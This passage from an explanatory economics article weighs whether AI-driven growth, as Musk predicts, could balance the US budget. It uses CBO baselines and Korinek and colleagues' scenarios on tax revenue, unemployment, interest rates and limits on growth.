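If the interest rate rises as much as growth, the two effects cancel out, and debt reaches about 124 percent of GDP in ten years, the same as with ordinary growth of 1.8 percent. This case, shown in the table's last column, is close to CBO's rule that rates rise roughly in line with productivity growth. The table somewhat overstates the effect of higher rates, because they would apply to existing debt only gradually.

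Congress could get a much better result by saving the new revenue. With 6 percent real growth, GDP in 2036 would be about $70 trillion instead of $47 trillion. If the government taxed the extra $23 trillion at only 15 percent and held program spending to the dollar amounts CBO projects, it would have a primary surplus of about $2.5 trillion, more than the $2.1 trillion of interest in CBO's baseline.

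The budget would be balanced, which is one of the stricter meanings of solving the debt. Musk's reply therefore works in theory at 6 percent growth, well below the double-digit rate he predicts. But it requires either that interest rates rise much less than growth or that Congress let the government shrink to a far smaller share of the economy.

### Which offsets would grow with the boom

Three of the five offsets get larger as growth gets faster, and Korinek and colleagues' scenarios show how quickly. All figures are for 2030. The last row applies the tax rates used earlier, about 24 percent on labor income and 15 percent on capital income.

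| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total labor income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Net return to capital (6.5% without AI) | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Tax on each extra dollar of GDP | 17 cents | 16 cents | 15 cents |

The offset from capital's share of income grows about as fast as GDP. Capital receives most of the gain even in the modest scenario, so the tax on each extra dollar falls only from 17 to 15 cents as growth speeds up. The extreme scenario still raises much more revenue than the others.

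The offset from displaced workers grows faster than GDP. The gain in output is about four times as large in the extreme scenario as in the substantial one, while the rise in unemployment is about ten times as large. Dynan and colleagues explain that speed matters because, when demand for a skill fades slowly, some workers retire and young people choose other careers, so employers lay off fewer people.

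**Interest rates.** The return to capital rises by 1.8 percentage points in the extreme scenario. If the government's borrowing costs rose as much, it would eventually pay almost $600 billion a year more in interest on its current debt. Korinek and colleagues note that their model leaves out the usual link between growth and returns, so the actual rise could be considerably larger.

The cost of longer lives depends on medicine rather than GDP. Three million more retirees would cost 0.4 percent of GDP in CBO's baseline and 0.3 percent of a $70 trillion economy. Superintelligent AI might lower death rates further. Congress sets defense spending, so an arms race wouldn't automatically cost more in a richer country. But if lawmakers kept defense at 2.8 percent of GDP and the economy reached $70 trillion, the military would get over $800 billion more in 2036 than CBO projects.

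The kind of AI matters as well as the speed. Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which businesses widely replace people with AI, the work becomes only moderately more productive, and new machines are hard to supply. GDP is 7.2 percent larger, but total labor income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. At the same tax rates, the government would collect less than 10 cents of each extra dollar, and replacing the lost income of office and professional workers would take 84 percent of the gain.

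Musk can draw on the opposite case. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about how easily the economy can add capital, such as computers and power plants:

| Supply of capital | GDP compared with no AI | Average wage | Net return to capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to expand | +21% | −9% | 10.3% |
| Main assumption | +32% | +10% | 8.3% |
| Expands without limit | +43% | +30% | 6.5% |

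If the economy could easily build whatever machines it needed, wages would rise strongly and the return to capital wouldn't rise, so two of the offsets would shrink. Robots that could build factories, power plants and more robots would push the economy in this direction, which gives Musk a reason to emphasize robots beyond promoting Tesla. But companies would first have to borrow and build on a huge scale before the robots could make building cheap.

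### What could keep growth below 10 percent

Very productive industries tend to become a smaller part of the economy, a problem known as Baumol's cost disease. Haver Analytics, an economic data company, explains that hospitals and schools have to match the wages that productive industries pay, and that average productivity growth falls as workers move into these sectors, where productivity grows more slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics already expects health care and social assistance to provide most of the growth in US jobs over the next decade.

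A simple example shows how strong this limit could be. Suppose everything the economy makes requires equal amounts of office work and physical work. If AI did all the office work for free and every office worker moved to a physical job, output would double and then stop growing. Doubling in ten years means growth of 7.2 percent a year. Growth of 10 percent a year for a decade would multiply output by 2.6, so machines would also have to take over a good part of the physical work.

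Korinek and colleagues find a similar limit in research. Even in their extreme scenario, AI's help with discovering new ideas raises productivity by less than 1 percent by 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks such as experiments. They call this a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some ways better AI could speed up further automation.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) doubts that AI will match even the internet boom. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, he argues that AI automates a different kind of work from earlier digital tools and creates a bottleneck that those tools largely avoided. He cites an adjusted San Francisco Fed measure that shows labor productivity growing just 0.2 percent in a year. Like the other weak figures so far, this is poor evidence about the size of a later boom.

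Capable robots would remove much of the limit on physical work, and Korinek and colleagues' scenarios don't include them. Musk's case for double-digit growth therefore depends more on robots than on software. Software can spread within months, but robots need factories, materials and electricity, and manufacturers would have to build millions of them before they noticeably changed a $32 trillion economy.

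### Whether ten years is the right horizon

Musk expects double-digit growth by mid-2027, so its effects would fall well within the ten years that Harris and colleagues study.

A ten-year horizon leaves out most of the benefit of a slower boom. In Dynan and colleagues' first scenario, the gain in GDP is about three times as large after 30 years as after ten. But the shorter horizon also leaves out most of the cost that Harris, Mehrotra and So projected from longer lives, and Congress has less time to spend the new revenue.

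Thirty-year projections are no more settled. Apollo's *AI could solve the US fiscal problem*, a chart from the investment company's chief economist, uses one of CBO's alternative scenarios to show debt leveling off instead of climbing through 2054. In this scenario, according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025), productivity grows half a percentage point a year faster and debt levels off at 113 percent of GDP without austerity. CBO didn't attribute the faster growth to AI alone.

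Dynan and colleagues assumed a similar boost to growth but started from CBO's 2026 baseline, and they estimated that debt would be 136 percent of GDP in 2056. A boost of that size had looked big enough to stabilize the debt under the 2025 baseline, but not under the 2026 one. Much of the difference probably comes from the worse baseline, since Congress passed the 2025 budget law between the two projections.
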